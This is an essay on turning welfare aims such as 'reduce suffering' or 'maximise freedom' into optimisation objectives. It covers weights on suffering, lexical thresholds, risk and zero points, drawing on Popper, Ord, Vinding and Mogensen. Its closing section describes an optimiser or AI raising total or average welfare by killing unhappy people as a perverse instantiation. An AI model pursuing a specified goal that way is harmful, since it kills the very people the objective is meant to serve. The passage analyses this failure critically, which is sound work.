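# Negative and Positive Welfare Objectives: How to Specify Them for Optimisation

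## What a welfare objective has to specify

A welfare objective is a goal of making lives go better. A government adopts one when it sets out to cut poverty, a charity when it ranks programmes by the illness they prevent, and a programmer when they design a system to choose whatever leaves its users happiest. Some welfare objectives aim to reduce something bad, such as suffering or coercion, and others aim to increase something good, such as happiness or freedom. Few people object to an aim like "reduce suffering", but a phrase that short doesn't specify enough to choose a policy or to check afterwards whether the policy worked. People disagree mostly about the missing details.

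Welfare, or well-being, means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the phrase "good for" to distinguish it from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Giving money to charity may be morally good, but it may or may not be good for the giver. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) also distinguishes means from ends. Wealth is useful only for what it brings, while welfare is whatever ultimately makes the life go well. Welfare can also be negative, as it is for someone in terrible and unending agony.

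Suffering is, roughly, experience that feels bad to the one who has it, from a dull ache to torture. It is narrower than low welfare. On some theories, a man's life is worse if his friends secretly despise him, even if he never finds out and never feels any worse.

Three more terms come from the theory of optimisation. An objective function is a rule that gives every outcome a number. An optimiser is any process that searches for the option with the best number, such as a shopper comparing prices per kilo, a health ministry dividing its budget or a program adjusting its own settings. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. One example is quality-adjusted life years, which Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well-being* describes as roughly a measure of how healthy a person is, often taken as an indicator of welfare. A perfectly healthy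 but desperately lonely person would score close to the maximum on this measure, even though their welfare may be low.

### Negative and positive objectives

A negative objective aims to reduce something bad and usually has a best possible value of zero, whereas a positive objective aims to increase something good and often has no upper limit. Minimising suffering and maximising "minus suffering" lead to exactly the same choices, so the minus sign alone makes no difference. The choice of quantity matters, and so does whether it has a limit, because an optimiser can finish removing suffering but may never finish increasing happiness.

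The words "negative" and "positive" have an older use in political philosophy, where they describe two kinds of freedom. Negative freedom is freedom from interference by others, and positive freedom is the ability to direct one's own life. In a welfare objective, the words give the direction of optimisation, with negative meaning minimise and positive meaning maximise, so either kind of objective can concern either kind of freedom. A minister who tries to minimise the number of people the police detain without charge has a negative objective about negative freedom. If she tries instead to maximise the number of things citizens may do without a permit, she has a positive objective about negative freedom. Reducing the number of adults who cannot read, on the ground that they cannot run their own affairs, would be a negative objective about positive freedom.

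The best-known welfare objective comes from classical utilitarianism, which holds that we should maximise total happiness minus total suffering, with equal weight on both. Jeremy Bentham's principle of utility, which utilitarianism.net's *Utilitarian Quotes* gives in modernised wording, is to approve or disapprove of every action according to its tendency to increase or lessen the happiness of those it affects. NPTEL's *Economic and utilitarian theories*, the notes to an Indian online course, says that classical utilitarians assume a gain in happiness and an equally large reduction in suffering have essentially equal value. For Bentham, the size of a pleasure or pain depended chiefly on its duration and intensity, so an hour of pain cancels an hour of equally intense pleasure.

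The modern discussion of negative objectives starts from an endnote to the fifth chapter of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper's wartime attack on totalitarian thought. Popper proposes replacing "Maximize happiness" with "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all", or "Minimize suffering" for short. He holds that suffering and happiness are not morally symmetrical, because helping people who suffer is much more urgent than making others happier. He also thinks the happiness formula is likely to produce a benevolent dictatorship. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* lists the evils he had in mind: poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease. In the same note he calls his formula one of the fundamental principles of public policy, "admittedly not the only one", and lists it between tolerance and the fight against tyranny.

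Negative utilitarianism is a family of views that give the reduction of suffering sole or overriding importance. R. N. Smart named it in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a short reply to Popper. Smart treated "minimise suffering" as a complete test of right action and objected that it would oblige a ruler to destroy the human race painlessly. According to Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Popper answered that this probably would follow from such a test, but that he had only offered a rule of thumb for public policy. Smart had read the phrase as a complete ranking of outcomes, whereas Popper meant it as one rule among three. In *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Knutsson and Vinding (2024) call a view strong when it is concerned only with minimising suffering or ill-being, and weak when positive welfare also counts but reducing suffering is generally most important.

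### The questions a short sentence leaves open

Take two sentences of the kind that politicians and engineers actually write down: "reduce suffering" and "maximise freedom". Before anyone can score an outcome by either of them, someone has to answer at least these questions:

1. Who counts?
2. What counts as suffering, or as freedom?
3. In what unit?
4. Where on the scale is zero?
5. How do good and bad weigh against each other?
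6. How do different people, and different times, add up?
7. Against which baseline do we measure change?

A welfare objective has to specify whose welfare counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that one account of welfare holds for every individual whose life can go well or badly, which includes other animals and perhaps AI systems. Some philosophers want separate accounts for adults and children, or for humans and other species. Even with an account of what welfare is, a health ministry still has to decide whether to count the mice in its laboratories. "Maximise freedom" also has borderline cases, such as children, prisoners, foreigners waiting at the border and people not yet born.

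What counts as welfare depends on the theory, and philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists that it is getting what one wants, and objective list theorists that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. A painkiller that leaves a patient confused and unable to work may reduce pain while frustrating most of what the patient wants, so a hedonist and a desire theorist can disagree about whether it helped. Disagreement about freedom is at least as wide, starting with whether a person too poor to travel is unfree to travel or merely unable to.

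A welfare objective also has to specify a unit. Ord points out that neither suffering nor happiness has an obvious natural unit. We might build a consistent scale for each and still not know how to compare the two. In a note to his ninth chapter, Popper considers Marxists who believed that a violent revolution would involve far less suffering than the chronic evils of capitalism, and he asks how they can evaluate the suffering in each case. Anyone who applies Popper's own formula to a large reform has to answer the same question. Freedom could be measured by counting options, but thirty brands of toothpaste would then score higher than the right to vote.

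The zero point is easy to overlook because a scale seems to come with one. Knutsson and Vinding compare two scales for the quality of a life. On the usual scale, a life can be negative, neutral or positive, with neutral at zero. On the scale they favour, it can only be flawed or flawless, and flawless is the maximum, at zero. A pleasant afternoon with a slight headache might be positive on the usual scale, but it is slightly negative on theirs. Similarly, a freedom scale might set zero at total subjection, which gives nearly everyone a positive score, or at the rights of an ordinary citizen, which gives a prisoner a negative score.

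How good and bad weigh against each other is the question on which classical and negative utilitarians part. A simple objective function shows the effect:

score = H − k × S

Suppose a plan's score is H − kS, where H is total happiness, S is total suffering and k is the weight on suffering. The plan would create 30 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and doing nothing scores zero. A classical utilitarian sets k at 1, gets 25 and goes ahead. Someone who sets k at 10 gets −20 and refuses. A strong negative utilitarian drops H altogether, gets −5 and also refuses. Some people would reject the formula itself, because they think no amount of happiness can make up for suffering beyond a certain depth. All these people want to reduce suffering, but they disagree about whether and how far happiness can offset it. Someone maximising freedom faces a similar choice about a quarantine order, which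 confines a few people and lets many others go out safely.

The classical slogan, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", already had a problem with adding up happiness. Isaiah Berlin's *Utilitarianism*, a paper from around 1937, points out that the slogan combines two quantities, the total amount of happiness and the number of people who get some, which need not rise together. If we go by the number of people, Berlin observes, we should make 1,000 people very slightly happier rather than use the same resources to relieve 900 others who will otherwise stay in acute agony. If we go by the total, we may have to favour whoever has the biggest appetites. Berlin also asks whether it makes sense to say that one person is happier than two others put together, in the way that one person can be happier than another. Popper's formula includes the words "for all", and he adds elsewhere that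 unavoidable suffering, such as hunger in a food shortage, should fall on people as equally as possible. That is a rule about distribution, which a total alone does not contain.

The same difficulty arises across time within a single life. Some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and gets worse, even if both contain the same total welfare. The problem is more serious between generations. Popper asks whether we can condemn one generation to suffer for the sake of later ones, and notes that sacrificing oneself is very different from sacrificing others. An objective that simply sums welfare over all times permits such a sacrifice whenever later generations gain more than the earlier one loses.

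Finally, "reduce" implies a comparison, but the sentence doesn't specify a baseline. Suppose a region had 100 units of suffering last year, would have 150 this year if nobody did anything, and has 120 under a new policy. Suffering is 20 units higher than last year but 30 lower than it would have been without the policy. The choice of baseline doesn't affect an optimiser that only ranks this year's options, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it does matter to anyone judging the policy afterwards. Popper's word "avoidable" suggests a comparison with what could have happened instead, which is sensible but much harder to observe than last year's figure. Similarly, a new speed limit reduces freedom compared with yesterday but may increase it compared with a road that people are too afraid to cross.

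### One sentence, many targets

People with ordinary values fill in these blanks in opposite ways, so common sense can't settle them. Suppose a town council resolves to reduce suffering and switches its school lunches to cheaper eggs from caged hens so that it can feed twice as many children. One councillor counts only people, adds up their hours of hunger and compares the total with last year's. She concludes that the policy succeeded. Another councillor counts every animal that can feel pain and gives lifelong confinement far more weight than a missed lunch, so he concludes that the council broke its own resolution. Both voted for the resolution, and its wording allows either reading. The same problem arises with freedom. A law against contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor reduces freedom if we count state interference with contracts, but increases it if we count the jobs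 a worker may take.

In *What is a heuristic imperative?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, participants discussed imperatives for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the mental work people do), including "reduce suffering" and "increase prosperity". One participant objected that nobody had defined the terms, and that every politician or pundit might agree with both phrases yet do nothing. Another replied that ChatGPT had a far more nuanced understanding of the matter than either of them. Even if that is true, relying on its understanding would leave the model to define the terms. It would still have to count some beings and leave out others, and the people relying on it would not know which unless its output showed them and they had some way to check.

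An optimiser needs a single function, which a sentence like "reduce suffering" does not provide. Whoever builds the optimiser has to fill in the missing details, and does so sometimes deliberately and sometimes just by using the data at hand. If those details are left open, an auditor has no single test to apply, and an organisation that wants to pass can usually find some reading of the sentence that it satisfies.

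The order of these decisions matters. The weights come first, because they determine whether happiness needs to be quantified at all. The zero point comes next, since nobody can give bad moments a special weight without knowing where bad begins. It then makes sense to define suffering, happiness and freedom precisely enough to measure them. Those measures are needed to work out what an optimiser would do, including how a proxy stops tracking its target under optimisation pressure, and then what limits would contain the damage if an earlier answer was wrong. The audit comes last, because the auditor needs all of these answers in writing.

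## Weighing suffering against happiness

The weight on suffering is easiest to examine when the same people exist whatever we choose, because we then don't have to decide whether creating a life does any good. Suppose a health service must choose between two drugs for 100 patients. Policy A gives them all a powerful new drug, which leaves 99 at a welfare of +10 and one, who reacts with constant pain, at −50. Policy B gives them all an older, weaker drug, which leaves everyone at +2.

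Let H be the sum of the positive scores and S the absolute value of the sum of the negative scores. Policy A has H = 990 and S = 50, and Policy B has H = 200 and S = 0.

### Five rules for one choice

Ord distinguishes four types of negative utilitarianism, which he calls absolute, lexical, lexical threshold and weak. Someone specifying a welfare objective could therefore choose from five rules, these four and classical utilitarianism.

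| View | Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | H − S | 940 | 200 | A |
| Absolute | −S | −50 | 0 | B |
| Weak | H − kS, with k above 1 | 990 − 50k | 200 | A if k is below 15.8, B if above |
| Lexical | Least S first; H only breaks ties | S = 50 | S = 0 | B |
| Lexical threshold | Least suffering beyond a set depth first; then H − S | One patient at −50 | Nobody below zero | B if −50 is beyond the threshold, A if not |

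The lexical rule is named after the way dictionaries order words, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same. Under this rule, happiness matters only when the options have equal suffering. The threshold rule gives this priority only to suffering beyond a certain depth and subtracts milder suffering from happiness. If the threshold is −40, the patient at −50 is beyond it and B is better. If it is −60, nobody is beyond it and A is better, by 940 to 200.

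The figure of 15.8 for k is the 790 units of extra happiness under A divided by the 50 units of suffering, so it depends on how each unit is defined. If the same agony counted as −100 instead of −50, the switch would come at k = 7.9, although nothing about the patients had changed. Setting k = 10 therefore doesn't specify a trade-off unless the units of happiness and suffering are also defined.

S also depends on whether we score whole lives or moments. Suppose each patient under B reaches +2 through 5 units of happiness and 3 of suffering, while the 99 lucky patients under A don't suffer. If we score moments, B contains 300 units of suffering and A only 50, so even someone who cares only about suffering should now choose A.

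People who prefer B may also be reacting to something other than the weight of suffering. Adding 100 to every score is one way to check. Policy A then leaves 99 patients at +110 and one at +50, policy B leaves everyone at +102, and nobody suffers. None of the five rules ranks B first any more. Anyone who still prefers B cares about equality or about whoever is worst off, and no value of k can represent that concern.

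Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" raises a similar problem. The happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child locked in a room, and many readers side with the few citizens who leave. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) argues that these readers object to using the child as a means, since leaving does nothing for her. He doesn't think their reaction shows a belief that no amount of happiness can make up for such misery. When he imagines instead that she lives in a far-off country, and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery but would be lost in the effort to rescue her, his own reaction fades. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Magnus Vinding answers that the child's misery is mild compared with how bad suffering can get, so a threshold could lie well beyond it. He adds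 that destroying a city may be bad for separate reasons. If both are right, Omelas is a poor test of how much weight to give suffering. The drug example is a bit better, because the patient's pain is a side effect that nobody uses as a means.

### Counting suffering alone, or first

A rule that counts only suffering ignores any welfare above zero. It ranks policy B equal to a drug that leaves all 100 patients at 0, and also to a miracle cure that leaves them at +1,000. Ord objects to such a rule by imagining a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, that is about to lose almost all its happiness. Its inhabitants would be left with only the pleasures of muzak and potatoes, an image from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone who counts only suffering has no reason to prevent this loss.

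Knutsson (2016) faults Ord's essay for making strong claims without caveats. The longest reply is the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, in which Vinding objects that words like "threat" and "reduced" lead us to picture disappointed people, even though Ord's case requires that nobody in the muzak world is bored or misses anything. Vinding would rather start with no world and ask whether to create the blissful one or the untroubled one.

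He is right that the wording is biased, but starting from nothing changes the question to one about creating lives. We can avoid both problems by supposing that the 100 patients have not yet had either future. Most people would probably still say that +1,000 is better for them than 0. Vinding points out that Epicureans and many Buddhists would disagree, because they hold that untroubled contentment leaves nothing to improve. The disagreement is about whether happiness that nobody would miss is good for the person who has it. If it is, a rule that counts only suffering leaves out something that matters.

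The lexical rule counts happiness only to break ties, so Ord adds a small pain to his utopia. One inhabitant pricks a thumb on a rose thorn and finds that the scent of the rose more than makes up for it. Under the lexical rule, we should sacrifice nearly all the happiness in that world to prevent the prick, including the happiness of the person we are sparing. Vinding replies that the moment of pain is itself a victim, and that pleasure at some other moment does nothing for it. But preventing a toothache next week does nothing for the painful moment in the dentist's chair either, and negative utilitarians still recommend going. They have yet to explain why preventing pain at another moment can justify a pain now if pleasure at another moment can't.

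Johan Gustafsson, another critic, looked for a counterexample that doesn't also apply to classical utilitarianism. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, his 2022 draft offers a choice between two outcomes for the same people. In the first, everyone has a century of pure bliss and then a pinprick. In the second, one person has a century of torture and everyone else has a century of neither pleasure nor pain. If the torture is as bad as three million pinpricks, minimising total suffering means choosing the second outcome for any population larger than three million, even though the first looks better for every person.

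Vinding answers that a threshold view avoids the problem, because on such a view no number of pinpricks adds up to torture. He also argues that classical utilitarians face cases he considers worse. One such case removes the bliss and compares two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a neutral century and then a tiny pain. In the second, one person has a century of torture, while everyone else has 50 years of tiny pains, 50 years of equally intense tiny pleasures and then two more tiny pleasures. If the torture is again as bad as three million of the tiny pains, classical utilitarianism favours the second outcome once there are slightly more than a million people. Gustafsson responds that anyone who finds this repugnant is imagining the pleasures as too weak. Vinding says that this response assumes the classical view is correct.

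Both cases get much of their force from adding up tiny amounts until they outweigh a huge one. In Gustafsson's case, the first outcome is also better for each person on ordinary views of welfare, and a plain sum of welfare can never rank an outcome that is worse for everyone above one that is better for everyone. To use this case against classical utilitarians, Vinding has to argue that people value their own pains differently from how the classical numbers imply. He cites an informal survey of 99 people by Brian Tomasik, in which roughly 45 per cent said they would not endure one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. The sample is small and the question is hypothetical, but this is the right kind of evidence.

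### What a weight on suffering measures

A weighted rule allows enough happiness to make up for a pinprick. Ord doubts that such a rule means anything, because it needs a common scale for suffering and happiness, and he can think of only two. If a unit is a fixed amount of moral importance, then a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness matter equally by definition, so k, the weight on suffering, has to be 1. If a unit is a fixed contribution to how well someone's life goes, k can be higher, but some trades that are good for everyone then count as losses. Suppose every patient wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness. Each ends up 5 units better off, but the trade counts as a loss whenever k is above 2.

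Vinding replies, in the Center for Reducing Suffering critique, that there is a third scale, how intense an experience feels. One can then say without contradiction that suffering of a given intensity is worse than happiness of the same intensity is good. He admits that it's questionable whether happiness and suffering share a scale of intensity, but adds that classical utilitarians need a common scale just as much. In a short video on Ord's objection, Benthamite suggests defining the units physically. One unit of happiness is the amount in the happiest brain anyone could build from a certain number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering is the amount in the most miserable brain anyone could build from the same number. That would give k a meaning, but nobody can build either brain, and a rule based on equal energy or equal numbers of neurons might produce different units.

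Felt intensity helps with Ord's bargain. If suffering of a given intensity is three times as bad for a person as equal happiness is good, then 5 units of suffering would take 15 units of happiness to outweigh, and the patient gets only 10. The bargain is then not in the patients' interest, and refusing it harms nobody. But this makes k part of each person's welfare score, where it has to reflect what is good for that person. If the −50 in policy A already includes the extra badness of agony, multiplying it by 16 counts that badness twice. A specifier can put the weight into each person's score or into the sum. Putting it in both needs a separate argument that society should be more averse to suffering than the people who suffer are, and that argument faces Ord's objection.

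People's own choices are some evidence about the size of the weight k. Ord mentions going to the gym, working hard to afford nicer food and sprinting for the bus to get to the theatre on time. Vinding answers that these may mainly prevent later suffering, such as ill health, cravings or the embarrassment of arriving late. He also notes that people smoke, so their choices aren't always good for them. The gym example does look like weak evidence for pure happiness. Still, one can redescribe almost any pleasure as relief from a craving, and if nothing would count against the redescription, it is little evidence about k.

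### The case for a threshold

Some people think happiness can outweigh ordinary pain but not the very worst suffering. In one argument for this threshold, we imagine living through every life in an outcome, one after another, and caring only about how each one feels. Choosing policy A would then mean living 99 pleasant lives and one at −50. If the bad life were instead 70 years of the worst torture imaginable, followed by any amount of bliss, defenders of the threshold say they would refuse, even if they knew exactly how the torture and the bliss would feel. They conclude that nobody should accept this trade on behalf of others either.

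Maximising total welfare is compatible with never letting happiness outweigh suffering beyond the threshold. A classical utilitarian may object that a large enough positive number always outweighs a negative one. This is true if welfare is measured in ordinary numbers, but maximising total welfare doesn't require this. We could describe each outcome by a pair of numbers, where the first is the number of people suffering beyond the threshold and the second is all other welfare. If −50 is beyond the threshold, policy A becomes (1, 990) and policy B becomes (0, 200). These pairs can be added, every person counts equally and any two outcomes can be ranked, but no increase in the second number makes up for an increase in the first.

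John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about choice under risk doesn't settle how to weigh suffering against happiness either. It shows that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if they were maximising the expected value of a single number. One condition, continuity, requires that for any best, middling and worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middling one for certain. Someone who refuses any chance of torture rejects continuity but can keep the other three conditions.

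So a threshold is coherent, but the case that one exists depends on the thought experiment, and there are reasons not to rely on it heavily. Someone who refuses ten billion years of bliss would probably refuse 10¹⁰⁰ years just as quickly, because people cannot intuitively grasp either number. This makes it hard to tell whether no amount of bliss would be enough or whether it would take an enormous amount. Also, if the suffering is beyond compensation because of how it feels, then 70 minutes of it should be as unacceptable as 70 years, and fewer people are likely to agree with that.

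### Suffering just short of the line

*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, a reply to an argument of this kind, compares one person whose suffering is just beyond the threshold with a billion people whose suffering falls just short of it. If the threshold concerns intensity, the billion must suffer to spare the one, and adding further billions changes nothing. A mugger who threatened to torture one person could therefore get someone with this view to inflict slightly milder agony on any number of others. Gustafsson's second counterexample, as the Center for Reducing Suffering reports it, also involves happiness. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, after which one person has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just short of severe. Under a sharp threshold, we have to choose the second outcome.

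Applying the threshold to the total amount of suffering lets a billion people's agony cross it too, but it also makes our choices depend on suffering they can't affect. Suppose the threshold is 60 units. Policy A causes 50 units of suffering and policy B causes none, but A produces more happiness. A stays below the threshold, so it wins. If someone broke a leg 10,000 years ago and suffered 20 units, the total is 70 under A and 20 under B, so B wins instead. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* treats this as a fatal flaw. For someone specifying an objective, it is at least a serious one, because nobody could apply the rule without knowing how much suffering history contains.

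The defender whose argument the essay attacks replied that suffering described as "barely not extreme" would feel very different from extreme suffering. On this view, we can make extreme suffering milder again and again without ever getting below the threshold, just as we can subtract a third from 1, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh and so on, and never reach 0.2. The arithmetic is correct, since the result never falls below one half. But these steps keep shrinking, and steps of equal size would eventually cross the threshold, so the defender needs an independent reason to think that experience changes sharply near it.

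A related idea is that the happiness needed to make up for suffering rises without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold. For instance, with a threshold at a depth of 60, we might require

happiness needed = s ÷ (1 − s/60)

for one person suffering at depth s. At a depth of 50 the price is 300 units, so policy A still wins by 690 to 200. At a depth of 56 the price is 840 and B wins, well before the threshold. At 59 it is 3,540, and at 60 no amount is enough. This makes the threshold much less abrupt, since suffering slightly milder than the worst is already almost impossible to make up for. It also makes the threshold less important. Most of the work is done by a weight that grows with the depth of suffering, and Ord's weak category already allows for such a weight.

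### The sequence argument

Ord argues more generally that any threshold needs a jump somewhere. He considers a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If a million people in pain at each level is only finitely many times as bad as a million at the next level down, then a million people in agony is only finitely many times as bad as a million pinpricks, and therefore only finitely many times as bad as one pinprick. Some amount of happiness makes up for one pinprick, so increasing that happiness in small steps eventually makes up for the agony. Anyone who denies the conclusion has to say which small step makes an infinite difference.

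*Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) discusses a version that uses temperatures. Someone burns at 500 degrees Celsius for a day, then at 490 degrees for ten days, then at 480 for a hundred, and so on down to 50 degrees for 10⁴⁵ days. If each stage is worse than the one before, the last must be the worst of all, although 50 degrees is merely uncomfortable at first. Vinding replies that temperature is not the same as suffering. Anyone exposed to 50 degrees for that long would end up in agony, so the last stage is not a collection of mild discomforts. He would place the threshold where suffering becomes unbearable, in the sense that the sufferer can't consent to it. A constant pain might cross that threshold only after several hours. He also allows the threshold to be fuzzy, because unbearableness comes in degrees.

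This deals with the temperature version, but Ord's series already consists of levels of suffering. Vinding replies to Ord that the phrase "finitely many times as bad" assumes that badness works like ordinary numbers, which a lexical view denies. One can hold that some suffering is worse than any number of pinpricks without calling it infinitely worse. That is fair, but it leaves open where in the series the change happens.

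*Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) offers a more interesting reply by applying a result by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz to suffering. One bad is *strongly inferior* to another if a single instance of it is worse than any number of the other. It is *weakly inferior* if some number of instances is worse than any number of the other. Suppose three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. In the sequence of one stubbed toe, one second of torment, two seconds and three seconds, the last is strongly inferior to the first, but none is strongly inferior to the one just before it.

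A formula can show how this is possible. Suppose each second of torment has a badness of 1, and n stubbed toes together have a badness of 2.5n ÷ (n + 9). Seven stubbed toes are then worse than one second of torment, and 37 are worse than two seconds. But the badness of stubbed toes never reaches 2.5, so no number of them is as bad as three seconds. The sequence argument fails here without any abrupt break.

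The drawback is that each additional stubbed toe counts for less, even though it hurts just as much. The first adds 0.25 to the total and the thirty-seventh only about 0.01, so we can't tell how bad one stubbed toe is without knowing how many other people have stubbed theirs.

### From two plausible premises to a threshold

Mogensen derives the threshold view from premises that don't mention a threshold. His argument concerns adding new lives to a population, and it relies on three structural principles. Completeness means that, of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Separability means that people who are the same in both options don't affect which option is better, so the badness of a stubbed toe can't depend on how many stubbed toes there are elsewhere.

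There are two further premises:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However good the lives we add, adding enough lives that are only just not worth living makes the outcome worse overall.

The proof has two stages. First, suppose that one tortured life is no worse than some number of slightly bad lives, say 1,000. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives are no worse than 2,000 slightly bad ones, and so on for any number of tortured lives. This contradicts the first premise, so even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

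The second stage starts with any population and adds any number of wonderful lives. By the second premise, there is some number of slightly bad lives that, if also added, would make the whole addition worse than adding no one. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together, so replacing them with it makes the addition worse still. So no number of wonderful lives makes up for one tortured life, which is the threshold view.

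The same steps work for people who already exist, if there are enough of them. Instead of adding lives, we move people from zero to a good, slightly bad or tortured level. The first stage of the proof also rules out answering the sequence argument by appealing to smooth thresholds. Given the three structural principles, weak inferiority implies strong inferiority, so any finite series from stubbed toes to torment must contain an abrupt break. Anyone who defends smooth thresholds must therefore reject separability or completeness.

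Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept the conclusion. He thinks its biggest problem is that it seems to favour extinction, which Vinding disputes. Each way of avoiding the conclusion also has a drawback. Mogensen can't take giving up transitivity seriously. Giving up separability means what we ought to prefer may depend on distant people whom we can't affect. He finds giving up completeness more plausible, but it doesn't help much, because there is still some number of tortured lives that no number of wonderful ones can make up for.

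Rejecting the first premise normally means accepting that billions of people in unrelenting agony could be better than a vast number of people whose lives are slightly bad. Classical utilitarians already accept this, since it follows from adding up welfare. One can also reject the premise by saying that neither outcome is better and that they are not equally good. This gives up completeness, but Mogensen shows that a weakened version of his conclusion still follows.

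Rejecting the second premise means accepting that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen describes such a view, in which each person's welfare is a pair of numbers. The first measures what is deep and important, such as autonomy or a meaningful life, and the second measures more trivial goods and bads. A wonderful life might be (1, 0) and a slightly bad one (0, −1). One wonderful life and a million slightly bad ones add up to (1, −1,000,000), which still ranks above zero because the first number takes priority. If a tortured life is (−5, 0), six wonderful lives are enough to outweigh it. Southan reaches the same conclusion in *Summary*, a short account of the paper. Without the second premise, a tortured life can be worse than any number of slightly bad ones, and very good lives may still outweigh it.

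The second premise looks like the easiest to give up. It seems obvious for lives that are clearly bad, and much less so for lives just below zero. But giving it up only moves the absolute priority from suffering to the best kinds of happiness, and we would then have to say which goods are important enough to have it. Anyone who rejects every such priority should reject the first premise, as the classical utilitarian does.

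### Choosing k, or a threshold and a rule for risk

The absolute and lexical rules seem easy to specify because they need no exchange rate between happiness and suffering. In practice, the lexical rule works almost like the absolute one. It uses happiness only to break ties in suffering, and two real policies almost never produce exactly the same measured suffering.

A weighted rule must specify the weight k, the units it applies to, whether it applies to lives or moments, and whether it stays the same for mild and severe suffering. A constant k of 16 is enough to choose policy B, but it applies equally to headaches, so a treatment that causes one unit of discomfort has to bring more than 16 units of happiness to be worthwhile. A weight that rises with the severity of suffering would better suit someone who worries mainly about agony.

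A threshold rule needs a depth of suffering, a minimum duration and some way of deciding borderline cases, since a health service has to approve or reject a drug even when the boundary is fuzzy. The rule also needs to cover risk, because real policies usually carry some chance of torture rather than making it certain or impossible. Michael Huemer objects that lexical views can't handle risk without absurdity. Mogensen sets this objection aside because Mogensen's own first premise is also lexical, but anyone specifying an objective has to address it.

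Suppose the new drug has only a probability p of leaving one patient at −50, and otherwise leaves all 100 at +10. On a weighted rule with k at 100, it is better than the old drug as long as p is below about 16 per cent. If the rule instead has a threshold at −40 and any chance of crossing it counts, the old drug is better even if p is one in a trillion. Nearly everything we do slightly changes the chance that someone will suffer terribly, so under this rule happiness would almost never affect a decision, even a choice between two flavours of ice cream.

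The obvious fix is to ignore very small probabilities, such as anything below one in a million, but this limit has to apply to a whole series of decisions rather than to each one separately. If a large health service makes two million decisions, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance of causing such suffering, every risk falls below the limit, yet there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one patient ends up beyond the threshold. Someone also has to decide where the series begins and ends.

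The other repair is to use a very large k instead of a threshold. With 100 patients whose scores are whole numbers between −50 and +10, any k above 1,000 ranks certain outcomes the same way as the lexical rule, because total happiness cannot differ by more than 1,000 and total suffering, if it differs at all, differs by at least 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the two rankings can differ. With k at 1,001, the new drug is still better whenever the chance of harm is below about 1.6 per cent. Someone who thinks that is too much risk can raise k further, and only someone who would refuse the drug at every probability of harm, however small, needs a threshold.

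## Setting the zero point when lives can begin or end

In the drug example, a classical utilitarian prefers policy A by 740 units. Adding 100 units to every patient's score doesn't change that lead, because the same 100 patients are alive under both policies. But if one drug also killed a few patients, or the policies led to different numbers of births, the extra units would go to more people under one policy than the other, and the ranking could change.

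### A price on every year of life

Suppose 1,000 people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the average is 4.5. If N is the number of people and z is the zero point, their total welfare is

total = N × (average − z)

With zero at 2 the total is +2,500, and with zero at 5 it is −500. An optimiser that can only improve these 1,000 lives will make the same choices either way, because N × z is the same for every option. If it also controls how many people there are, its choices can depend on the zero point. Adding another 1,000 people with the same average would bring the total to +5,000 with zero at 2 and to −1,000 with zero at 5. More such lives therefore count as an improvement with zero at 2 but as a loss with zero at 5, where having nobody at all would score higher than leaving things as they are.

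Moving the zero point can change which option ranks higher, even when the average life is good both before and after the move. Suppose 1,000 people average 4.5, and their government can either raise that average to 5.5 or add 500 people who also average 4.5. With zero at 2, adding people gives the higher total welfare, 3,750 against 3,500. With zero at 3, improving lives gives the higher total, 2,500 against 2,250. The two options tie when zero is at 2.5, which is well below the average under either option.

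The same applies to the length of a life. If we score each year separately, every year that someone lives adds its rating minus the zero point, z, to the total, so a year raises the total only if its rating is above z. A treatment that gives a patient five more years at a rating of 4 adds 10 to the total if zero is set at 2, but subtracts 5 if zero is set at 5.

For an optimiser that can end lives, individual welfare levels matter as well as the average. Suppose half of the 1,000 people are at 2 and half are at 7. With zero set at 5, their total welfare is −500, and painlessly killing the unhappy half raises it to +1,000. Raising each of the unhappy people to 5 would produce the same total but would probably take more resources. Killing them would be a perverse instantiation, a way of satisfying the wording of a goal that defeats its purpose.

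Switching from total to average welfare doesn't help much. Subtracting a constant z from everyone's welfare lowers every average by z, so it doesn't change the ranking of outcomes in which somebody is alive. But under this objective, killing the unhappy half raises the score from 4.5 to 7, wherever zero is. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, an economic model of the risk that AI causes human extinction, Growiec and Prettner (2026) warn that an AI maximising average welfare could favour anything from birth control to killing. An empty world has no average, so someone still has to decide what score to give it.

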